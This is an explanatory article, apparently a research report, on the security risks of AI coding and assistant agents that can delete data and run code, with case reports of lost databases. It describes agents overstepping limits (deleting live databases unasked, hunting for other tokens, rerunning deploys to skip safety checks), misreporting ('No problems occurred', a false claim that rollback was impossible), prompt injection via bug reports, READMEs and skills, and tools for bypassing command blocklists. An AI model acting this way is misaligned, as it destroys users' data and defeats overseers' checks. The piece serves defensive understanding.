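# Security risks of AI agents that can both delete data and run code

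## How agents delete data and run code

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, like the one behind ChatGPT, chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The best-known agents write software. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor work on a programmer's own computer, where they edit files, start programs and try again when something fails. Other agents handle mail, calendars or servers. Many agents can both run code, including code the model has just written, and delete or overwrite files and databases.

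*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files they could access. In some, the agent wiped a whole drive or erased the user's home directory. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for a setting that lets an agent act without asking for permission.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out. In an agent, the software around the model, called the harness, carries out the model's tool calls and applies permission rules.

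The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, a short structured text that might name the tool `shell`, the command `cat README.md` and the folder to run it in. Nothing on the computer changes until the harness runs the call. The harness either runs or refuses it, adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which replies again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call in it, and a single request can take hundreds of calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer at OpenAI, describes the cycle step by step.

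The model's only information about the state of the computer is therefore the text that comes back. If a command deletes a file and prints nothing, the conversation contains no record of the deletion. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. A refusal also comes back as text, and according to Anthropic's documentation, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. When a conversation outgrows the amount of text that the model can take in, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, which may omit an early instruction such as "leave the database alone".

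### One bug, two kinds of tool

Suppose a programmer keeps the code for a small online shop on her laptop. She tracks it with Git, a version control system that stores every version of a file she commits, and keeps the orders in a database. The order page crashes whenever a customer has left the phone number blank, so she asks an agent to fix it.

The model calls the shell tool with the command `npm test`, which runs the project's automatic tests. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which shows that one test failed. The model calls a read tool on the file `orders.js`, finds the line that assumes a phone number, and calls an edit tool to change it. The same folder contains `orders_old.js`, a forgotten copy that nothing uses, and the model calls a delete tool to remove it. The programmer has also connected a tool for her database, which the model uses to drop a leftover table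 called `orders_tmp`, deleting it and all its rows. The model runs `npm test` again, every test passes, and it tells the programmer that it has fixed the bug.

The delete tool and the drop-table tool are dedicated tools, meaning each does one fixed operation. The harness can check each call before it runs. For example, when an agent calls the delete tool on `orders_old.js`, the harness can determine from the tool name and the file name that the call will delete that file.

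The shell tool is a code execution tool, meaning it runs shell commands or programs written by the model. (A shell is the part of an operating system that takes typed commands and starts programs.) Here the harness receives only the command `npm test`. That command starts a script, which starts other programs, and nothing in the command shows what those programs do. In this shop, the tests begin by emptying every table so that each run starts from the same state, a common practice when testing software that uses a database. The largest deletion of the session therefore happened in its first step, through a tool that few people would think of as a deletion tool. The configuration file determines which database the tests emptied, and so whether they deleted a few invented orders or the shop's real ones.

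The model can also write its own program, and a few lines of Python are enough to read the database password and drop a table. Even a single file can be deleted with `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, and Zhong and colleagues call the remaining alternatives countless. A coding agent can hardly do without the shell, because the dedicated tools cover a fixed set of operations and the agent has to run tests, builds and whatever else the project needs. Some recent designs give the agent only a shell.

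### Destructive operations and irreversible actions

A destructive operation deletes or overwrites data, whether or not anyone can undo it. An irreversible action is one that the people it affects cannot undo. Many actions are both destructive and irreversible, but some are only one of the two.

Deleting `orders_old.js` is destructive, but it is reversible if the programmer had committed the file to Git, because one command restores it. If she wrote the file that morning and had not yet committed it, Git has no copy. Git also skips files that its user has told it to ignore, which are often sensitive or very large. Git stores its history in an ordinary folder named `.git`, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite that folder too.

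Suppose the agent drops the table of orders. With a backup from last night, the programmer can reload it, losing only the orders that came in since and probably an afternoon of work. Without a backup, she loses all the orders. The command is `DROP TABLE orders` in both cases, so reading it doesn't show whether a backup exists. If she has no backup but a hosting company runs the database, its staff may hold an internal copy that she can't access. She can then recover the orders only if the company decides to help.

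Some actions are irreversible even though they destroy nothing. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, the owner can change the password but cannot undo the disclosure.

Zhong and colleagues sorted their reports, which covered both harm and attacks demonstrated by researchers, by how well the user could recover. Where the outcome was known, 31% were easy to repair, for instance from Git, and 29% took substantial effort, for instance with backups. In 17% the user permanently lost part of the data, typically uncommitted work, and in 23% all of it. These cases come from public reports, and people seldom post about a file they quickly restored, so easy recoveries are probably more common than these figures suggest.

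### Where an agent's rights come from

When a user starts a harness on a laptop, the operating system by default gives it the user's own rights. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists "any command you could run" as what the agent can reach through the terminal. The operating system checks which account a program runs under, not whether the user or the agent chose the command, so an agent fixing a web shop can in principle delete the user's family photographs. Of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed for impact, 42% involved damage outside the project folder, to system files, personal files or secrets.

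Databases and online services keep their own lists of who may do what, and an agent's rights on them come from credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let whoever holds them act on a system. The shop's code needs a password to open its database, and programmers commonly keep such passwords in a configuration file in the project folder, often named `.env`. Any program that the agent starts in that folder can read the file and then do to the database whatever the password allows. The database receives a correct password and a valid command, and it cannot detect that a model chose the command.

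Cloud services, which rent out servers and storage over the internet, work in a similar way. When a programmer logs in with the provider's command-line program, it saves a token on her disk, and later commands use the token without asking her to log in again. The token usually carries all the rights she needs for her job. If she can delete servers, an agent using the token can too, even if she only asked it to look into a phone number.

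Agents that act as general assistants collect still more credentials. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users can extend with add-ons, and three similar programs. To work on a user's behalf, such an assistant needs keys for the language model, logins for the user's accounts, access to local files and plug-ins for outside services. The researchers say this makes it a prime target for attackers.

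### Tools written by others

Agents load tools that do not come with the harness, such as the shop's drop-table tool, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to data and services. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). A developer writes a server, a program that offers one or more tools, and any application that supports the protocol can use them. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server can run on the user's machine or on the internet, and the application that hosts the model is responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining the user's consent. When it released the current version of the protocol on 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, but download counts include automatic installations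 and are a poor measure of the number of users.

In the Model Context Protocol, a server can label a tool as destructive, as opposed to one that only adds data. An application should assume that an unlabelled tool is destructive, according to the protocol's reference for programmers. The labels are only hints, and a server can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files, according to a March post by Model Context Protocol (2026). The current labels also don't distinguish moving data to the trash from deleting it permanently. A proposed "reversible" label is meant to make that distinction, because a destructive tool might still be reversible (Model Context Protocol, 13 March 2026).

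Some of these tools have features of both kinds in the shop example. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists `execute_sql`, which takes the text of a query for BigQuery, Google's service for storing and analysing large data sets. SQL is the language programs use to query and change databases, and its `DROP TABLE` statement deletes a table. A tool that accepts any SQL has a name and a specific purpose, like a dedicated tool, but the model writes the code that the tool runs. What such a tool can destroy depends on which statements the server allows and what permissions the tool's account has.

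### Prompt injection

The agent loop gathers the user's request, the harness's instructions and the output of every tool into one conversation. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in text that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A stranger could send the shop a bug report telling any AI assistant to empty the table of orders. Models cannot reliably tell such an instruction from a genuine request. Pirch and colleagues found that all four assistants they examined feed trusted and untrusted text into the same conversation.

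Zhong and colleagues traced 21 of their 290 reports to instructions that attackers had injected into project files, web pages and issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. In 130 reports, a wrong action by the model was the cause or one of the causes, with no attacker needed. The agent pursued the wrong goal, went beyond what the user had asked for, or botched a command.

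### The three usual guards

Many users tell the model to leave certain things alone. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, such an instruction influences what the model tries but doesn't change what the harness allows. The guards below all work outside the model.

**Rules on dedicated tools.** The harness runs these tools itself, so it can check the tool and file in each call against a list of rules. It can then allow the call, refuse it or show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow the action before the harness carries it out. The rules do not apply when the agent uses the shell to start a Python script that opens the files itself.

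**Filters on command text.** The harness compares shell commands with patterns and might, for example, refuse any that begin with `rm`. Of the six coding harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, five came with default filters, ranging from 10 rules in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code, and Cursor had none. These filters check only a command's wording, not its effect, and Anthropic cautions that its own command rules are not a security boundary.

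**Sandboxes.** A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. The operating system enforces the limits, so they apply no matter how the model words a command. They also apply to every program the command starts. Of the same six harnesses, only Codex and Cursor switched a sandbox on by default, and both offered to rerun a failed command outside it.

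A sandbox around the shell does not cover an agent's other tools. Claude Code's sandbox does not govern its built-in tool for reading files, and University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* describes this as the point users most often misunderstand. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. In the shop, the drop-table tool is therefore outside the sandbox.

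## Threat models: why the two abilities together are harder to guard

A threat model describes what can go wrong in a system, what could cause it and what each cause requires. For agents that can both delete data and run code, the main difficulty is that a guard on a deletion tool controls only that tool, while code execution creates many other ways to lose the data.

### A guard on one route

Suppose the owner of the web shop replaces her drop-table tool with a more restricted one called `delete_rows`. It takes the name of a table and a condition, such as "orders older than five years", and the harness shows her an approval prompt before every call. She also gives the agent a Python tool to analyse her sales. The programs it runs have to read the orders, so their environment holds the database address, including the same user name and password that `delete_rows` uses.

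The guard then fails in four steps:

1. The `delete_rows` tool logs in to the database and sends it a `DELETE` statement. The database carries out the statement because the password belongs to an account with the right to delete.
2. A Python program of about four lines can read the address from its environment, log in to the same account and send the same statement.
3. The approval prompt appears only when the model calls `delete_rows`, and the Python program never calls it.
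4. Python can therefore do everything to the orders that `delete_rows` can do, without a prompt.

The prompt covers only one way of deleting the orders, and step 2 makes another possible. If the Python programs logged in with a read-only account, the database would refuse the statement, and the prompt would protect the orders from both tools. The two tools are hard to guard together because their shared credential lets both delete the same data.

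An agent can end up on the unguarded route without any attacker, by looking for a way around an obstacle. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, drawing on the company's internal incident log, describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and then searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another case, a deploy command failed a safety check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check.

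Claude Code's auto mode takes these overlapping effects into account. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. When a user switches it on, Claude Code drops any standing permission that amounts to running arbitrary code, such as permission for every shell command, for Python or for the scripts of a package manager like npm. Otherwise, the commands most capable of causing damage would run without the second model checking them. Anthropic concedes that any list of such permissions will be incomplete.

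Code that an agent runs can alter the safeguards as well as the data. If a harness keeps its permission rules in an ordinary file, a program with the user's rights can edit that file. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an analysis of coding harnesses, treats an agent that can rewrite its own policy files as having already escaped control.

### Deletion by an ordinary command

In the `delete_rows` example, the model writes a deletion into its program, but running the shop's `npm test` against the live database can delete data without the model writing any deletion.

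*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents a working copy of this situation, modelled on the 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In the copy, a user reports that the search function of a demo application is broken. The project's README states that the preview, test and live versions share one database, and the test setup recreates a table of executives in it. An agent that repairs the search and runs `make test` to check its work wipes 1,206 live records. The same command does no harm in a second copy, where the tests create their own temporary database.

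A filter that recognised every way of writing a deletion would still allow `make test`. A careful person asked to approve the command would probably allow it too, since good programmers run the tests after a repair. The information needed to judge the command is in the README and the configuration file, which a check on the command alone does not cover.

The code may also run on another machine. Many software teams use a CI/CD service, which automatically builds, tests and publishes their software when someone changes the code. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) considers an agent that runs inside a sandbox but can start a CI/CD workflow. The workflow runs outside the sandbox, often with production credentials and the right to change live servers, so the agent can indirectly use rights it lacks itself. Even an agent with no shell can run code this way if it can edit a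 script and start the workflow that runs it.

### Ambient authority

The Python program can delete orders because it runs in the environment that holds the password, though nobody decided to give it that ability. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning rights that any program in an environment can use by running there. On most computers a new program inherits the environment variables of the program that started it, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* lists cloud credentials and language model keys among the things a harness passes on unless it removes them first.

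Goel, who works at Microsoft, describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, an execution environment and the privileges available there. Risk arises when those privileges exceed what the task requires and spread through tool calls. Goel assumes that the agent is well-meaning but fallible and that the servers, databases and workflows all work as designed, so none of the harm depends on a software bug. Goel also distinguishes ambient authority from giving an agent a more powerful tool than its job requires. For example, a shell is too powerful a tool for an agent that only edits text files, whereas a password stored in the shell's environment is ambient authority. Removing the shell fixes the excess power, while clearing the environment removes the ambient authority even if the agent keeps the shell.

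In a small experiment on an agent using GPT-5.1, Goel tested restricting the agent's tools and removing secrets from its environment. In one scenario, the agent used the shell in four of ten runs even though file tools were enough for the task. Restricting the tool list reduced this to zero, but task completion fell from 70% to 60%. In another scenario, the agent's commands exposed secrets from its environment in all ten runs. Removing the secrets prevented exposure in all ten runs, and the agent still completed every task.

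### The confused deputy

The idea of a program misusing its rights on someone else's behalf is much older than language models. The classic account, Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, recalls an incident in which data was overwritten at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would store debugging information. The compiler also had its own right to write files in its home folder, where it kept usage statistics.

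A compiler at Tymshare had permission to write to the folder that held the company's billing records. When a user gave the name of the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler open the file, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, its user and its own licence, which it had "no way to keep ... apart". Checking for the name of the billing file would not have helped much, since the folder held other sensitive files. Tymshare's rules on which program could open which file kept growing until one version contained fourteen ANDs and ORs. Each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. Hardy's solution was the capability, which both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would have written the debugging output with a capability supplied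 by the user, and no user had one for the billing file.

An agent can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its own access on someone else's behalf. A stranger who hides an instruction in a bug report has no rights to the shop's database, but the agent that reads the report does. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* identifies the agent's two sources of instructions as the person who installed it and whichever outside text or tool description it retrieved last.

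Hardy's remedy only partly applies to AI agents. A compiler's author can write code that uses the user's key for one file and the compiler's own key for another. A language model cannot reliably separate its instructions by who gave them, but the owner can still decide which keys exist in the environment. For example, if an agent that reads bug reports has no key to the orders, no bug report can make it delete them.

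### Three routes to harm

**The agent's own mistake.** This threat requires only that the agent has permission to destroy something and that a request or an environment is easy to misread. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes about the blast radius, which is everything a wrong action could damage. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though she may have meant only the copies on her own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

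**Injected instructions.** An injection attack succeeds only if the attacker can place text where the agent will read it, the model follows that text, and the agent has rights worth misusing. Code execution makes the last condition easier to meet. An injected request to call `delete_rows` produces an approval prompt that the shop's owner can refuse, but an injected request to run a Python program does not. In one of Goel's scenarios, an attacker writes shell commands into a README as if they were part of the project's normal analysis. The agent runs them, and they have access to whatever credentials the environment contains.

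The harm can come from a **malicious component** that the user has installed, such as an MCP server, a software package or a "skill", which is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. The attacker has to write the component or alter it after people have come to trust it. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) reports a demonstration in which Cursor loaded a skill for handling tickets in Linear, a task-tracking program. The skill contained an instruction to drop a database table called `insurance_claims`, and the agent did so with credentials it already had. The security vendor Eve Security staged the demonstration, and Migdal recommends a security platform between agent and database, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common such skills are. A malicious package can do harm whether or not the model follows any instruction,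 because its code uses the ambient authority directly once the agent installs and runs it.

Public evidence so far suggests that most harm from AI agents comes from mistakes. Wang and colleagues selected 199 agent incidents that were suitable for rebuilding. Of the 72 that caused harm in real use, 62 involved no attacker and two were prompt injection. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, and 76 of those were prompt injection. Some of this difference arises because researchers look for attacks while users notice accidents, and because successful attackers have reasons to keep quiet. Still, a defence that only searches for injected text would not have prevented most of the known losses.

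Anthropic also considers the threat of a misaligned model, one that pursues its own goal, but wrote when it introduced auto mode that it did not see this in practice. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) treats the model as fully untrusted, whatever its motive. The system must then stay safe even if an attacker controls every action the model proposes, so a defence cannot consist of instructions to the model.

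OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) announces ten categories, written in response to reported incidents. Injected instructions mostly fall under agent goal hijack, and malicious components under supply chain vulnerabilities. The combination of deletion and code execution falls under three more, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines. Tool misuse covers legitimate tools used wrongly because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. Identity and privilege abuse covers inherited credentials, and unexpected code execution covers code that runs without proper isolation or review. For example, a Python program that finds the database password and empties the table of orders belongs in all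 three.

The remaining categories are memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Replit deletion as their example of a rogue agent, a category they associate with misalignment and concealment. Wang and colleagues tested a different explanation, that the shared database was the cause. Which explanation is right determines whether the remedy is a better model or a second database.

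### Expected loss

A simple formula helps to compare defences:

expected loss = chance of a wrong destructive action × data within its reach × share that cannot be recovered

Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent takes a wrong destructive action in one session out of 1,000, the action reaches all 20,000 of the shop's orders, and a nightly backup covers 99% of them. The expected loss is 0.001 × 20,000 × 0.01, or 0.2 orders per session. Without the backup, it is 20 orders per session. That average can make the risk look smaller than it is, because one session in 1,000 loses all 20,000 orders and the rest lose none.

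Approval prompts, command filters, defences against prompt injection and better models all make a wrong action less likely, but seldom impossible. In Goel's experiment, filtering the text that the agent read cut successful injections from nine runs in ten to five in ten. Sandboxes and privilege separation, which keeps the rights to destroy important data away from generated code, reduce the amount of data that a wrong action can reach, whatever its cause. Backups and undo reduce the share of destroyed data that nobody can recover. Fokou's design, for example, saves the affected data before each destructive operation so that the system can restore it.

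Adding a code execution tool can raise all three factors. It gives the agent more ways to delete something by accident and lets it reach everything its credentials allow. If those credentials also cover the backups, a single program can delete both the data and its backups. In that case, multiplying the three averages underestimates the loss, because the actions that reach the most data also leave the least to restore. A more careful estimate calculates the loss for each possible action and then takes the average.

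Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, do something close to this in order to price insurance for agents. Their method gives every action a score and multiplies it by a weight for irreversibility between 0 and 1, so an action with weight 0 adds nothing to the estimated risk, however uncertain or far-reaching it is. Some of the weights are:

| Action | Weight |
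|---|---|
| Read, search or dry run | 0.00 |
| Write to a version-controlled file | 0.10 |
| Write to an unversioned file | 0.60 |
| Run a reversible shell command | 0.65 |
| Delete with a way to restore | 0.70 |
| Send an email | 0.80 |
| Run a destructive shell command | 0.95 |
| Delete permanently | 1.00 |

Xu and colleagues assigned these weights rather than measuring them. The order is plausible, but no data show that a deletion that can be restored is seven times as serious as an edit to a version-controlled file, which can also be undone. They advise users to override the weights where backups or approval steps change what is reversible. Experts accepted 295 of 300 risk and loss labels unchanged. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the labels but not for the size of the losses, which they calibrated on public incidents because no insurance claims for agents were available. Removing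 irreversibility hurt their risk ranking more than removing any other component, but that test used simulated sessions in which they had generated the irreversibility scores from the true chance of failure.

Their worked example also shows how a scoring rule can miss the indirect form. An agent repairs a date-reading program and then runs a migration, a script that changes the contents of a live database. The migration gets a weight of 0.90 and accounts for nearly all of the estimated loss of $6,453. Running the tests, one step earlier, gets 0.00. That weight is right if the tests use a separate database, but in the rebuilt Replit case it would rate `make test`, the step that destroyed 1,206 records, as harmless.

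### Two objections

A dedicated deletion tool makes an agent safer because the harness can see which table a call to `delete_rows` names and can limit how many rows it removes. If the agent also has a shell, it may be able to delete data through commands that are much harder to check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on ShellSieve, a program that uses a language model to propose ways around lists of forbidden commands and then tries them in a sandbox. Of 1,709 lists collected from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

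But this compares a deletion tool with a shell, and the agent has both. Removing `delete_rows` while Python still has the password would make things worse, because every deletion would then go through the route that is harder to check. The check gets its full value if the agent keeps `delete_rows` and Python loses the password. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls against a policy but can control only the tools routed through it. The gateway therefore comes with a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports a failure if the gateway is installed alongside built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with it.

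The check also has to be outside the model's control. Some deletion tools take confirmation through an input called `confirm`, which the model fills in itself. In tests reported in *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set `confirm` to true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested confirmation and without asking the user. The user had requested these deletions, so the outcome was not wrong, but the value "true" was not evidence that anyone had confirmed them.

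The other objection is that an agent can destroy data without running any code. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant built on OpenClaw whose user had told it only to suggest deletions. When the conversation grew too long, the harness compressed it and lost the instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails. A tool for deleting mail is enough to cause such a loss, so the ability to delete is dangerous by itself. This is consistent with the argument from overlapping effects.

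If an assistant can reach a mailbox only through a mail tool, a rule in the harness that stops it after five deletions and asks the user would save most of the messages. The same rule does little if the assistant can also run a program with the mailbox password, because the program can delete messages without using the mail tool. An assistant can do harm without running code, but the ability to run code makes simple rules like this one much less effective.

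This reasoning can identify an unguarded route but not how often agents take it. Goel's percentages come from ten runs per condition of one model, in scenarios designed to bring out the risk, and Goel presents them as an illustration, not an estimate of how common the behaviour is. Accident reports give at best the number of sessions that went wrong. Calculating the chance in the formula also requires the number that went well, which hardly anyone reports.

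## Case reports of lost databases and files

The five cases below happened between July 2025 and September 2026, and none involved an attacker. The important facts in each are what the user asked for, how the agent deleted the data, whose access it used, which safeguard was in place and why it did not prevent the deletion, and how much of the data was recovered.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

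Replit sells a service in which an agent builds web applications from written requests and Replit hosts them. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was testing the service in what NDTV calls a 12-day coding experiment. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period when he had ruled out any changes to the software.

SaaStr, Lemkin's company, gives the fullest account of the cause. It says the agent had direct access to the live database while working on the development version of the application, and ran destructive commands on the real data after its queries came back empty. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because no one there had realized that the preview and development versions shared a database.

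Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, and SFist (2025) reports that the agent also had a directive to show all proposed changes before making them. Both safeguards were instructions to the model, and no public account mentions anything in Replit's harness that enforced them.

Lemkin then asked about a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state. The agent told him that this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY reproduces his later post: "Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) writes that he recovered the data manually, which may describe the same rollback. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it unacceptable and said that Replit had backups and a one-click restore. The Stack, the most sceptical of the reports, suggests that Lemkin believed the agent when he could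 have checked Replit's manual.

Masad promised a refund and a postmortem, and Replit began to separate development databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, a published application has its own production database. Replit creates this database automatically on its newer infrastructure, while owners of older databases have to set it up themselves when they publish.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt the SaaStr incident so that the project's tests empty the live database. Their version supports the view that a shared database can cause such a loss, but it doesn't establish how the loss at SaaStr happened. According to SaaStr, the agent issued the destructive commands itself.

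### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

DataTalks.Club runs free data engineering courses. Its course platform stored two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries in a database at Amazon Web Services (AWS). In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata, founder Alexey Grigorev describes how he lost that database.

Grigorev managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. The command `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to match the description, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` deletes every resource in the state file.

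On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate. He added the new site to the existing Terraform setup anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The loss then took four steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the course platform as if it did not exist and began to build everything afresh. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but some duplicates already existed.
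2. He asked the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line program and delete only those.
3. Meanwhile he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file, which listed the entire course platform, replaced the current one. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and let it continue. The command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers.

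Before the third step, the same command would have removed little more than the duplicates. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but omits the decisive event, which was the return of the missing state file. The file's absence had only produced surplus resources.

The agent ran these commands from Grigorev's machine, evidently with the same AWS access he had. Terraform normally displays its plan and waits for a person to type "yes", but his timeline records an auto-approve command, which skips that step. He turned on AWS's deletion protection for databases only afterwards. Grigorev was the last safeguard, and although he was watching, he found the agent's reason convincing.

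He had counted on AWS's nightly snapshots, but the deletion request had covered those too. Around midnight he upgraded to a support plan that adds about 10% to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He writes that without the snapshot, the loss would have been permanent for the older courses.

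Grigorev says the incident was his own fault. He now reviews every Terraform plan himself and runs the commands by hand. He also keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a script builds a new database from the latest backup and queries it to check that the backup works.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. It kept its data at Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database with a single request to Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he wrote while the data was still missing, and Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave his company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails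 fix that*.

Crane writes that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it encountered a mismatched credential. It set out to fix this by deleting a Railway volume, which is a virtual disk. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had asked it to delete anything. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS used the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. Both accounts can be true, because the assignment concerned staging but nothing confined the agent to staging.

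The agent looked for an API token, a key that lets programs send commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used the shell to run `curl`, a standard program for sending requests over the internet, with the token and a `volumeDelete` instruction. Crane reported that the deletion took nine seconds. Neither he nor Abdelwahab mentions an approval prompt from Cursor.

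Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and he says Railway gave no warning that it could also delete volumes. He describes every Railway token as effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies that Railway has four levels of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project, or specific permissions that a user grants to an outside application. This token had the widest level, and he concedes that Railway's setup process made that level the easiest to choose. But as he describes them, the account, workspace and project tokens differ in how much of a customer's property they cover, and he doesn't say that any of them could be limited to web addresses.

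When critics wrote that Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age. He had not meant to give the agent access, but the token it found still worked.

PocketOS had safety rules in its project files, and Cursor adds its own instructions to the model. The rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. The agent deleted the data with a request to the hosting company, Railway, rather than a Git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion, although its purpose is obvious. Railway had a better guard in its dashboard, the web page where people manage their projects. A volume deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours, whereas a `volumeDelete` request took effect at once.

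Railway's staff knew about this difference. Another customer had lost a database volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee explained that a `volumeDelete` request deletes the volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

Press reports of the recovery conflict, mainly because they describe different days. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes its backups, and Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover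 the rest.

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full" and quotes Crane's post of 27 April, which relayed the news from Railway's chief executive. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and he says the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Techzine, however, reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data. An entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss" in a summary marked as AI-generated. Both match what Crane wrote before the recovery. His later post is better evidence because he had been attacking Railway in public and had contacted lawyers,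 so he had little reason to exaggerate its success. However, only Railway says outright that nothing is missing.

Railway's changelog entry *Undoable volume deletes* (1 May 2026) says that volumes deleted by API request can now be recovered for 48 hours, as in the dashboard, and gives the agent's deletion as the reason for the change. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting backups. On tokens, he promises only that Railway will look again at how it presents the choice.

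He also recommends Railway's MCP server, which offers agents a fixed set of tools and stores no tokens on disk, and claims that an agent using it cannot "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS had a shell and found a token in a file, so it could have sent the same request even with the MCP server connected.

### A database mistaken for scratch space, July 2026

Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. It is my fault"), retells a developer's Reddit post about another data loss. It began with a command that sounds as though it only compares things.

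The developer was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website. He connected Claude Opus 5 to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to read the code, run commands and repair database problems on its own. The project used Prisma, a toolkit that stores each change to a database's structure as a migration.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. For this comparison, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds by running all the migrations in order. The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database and rebuilt it from a folder of outdated migrations.

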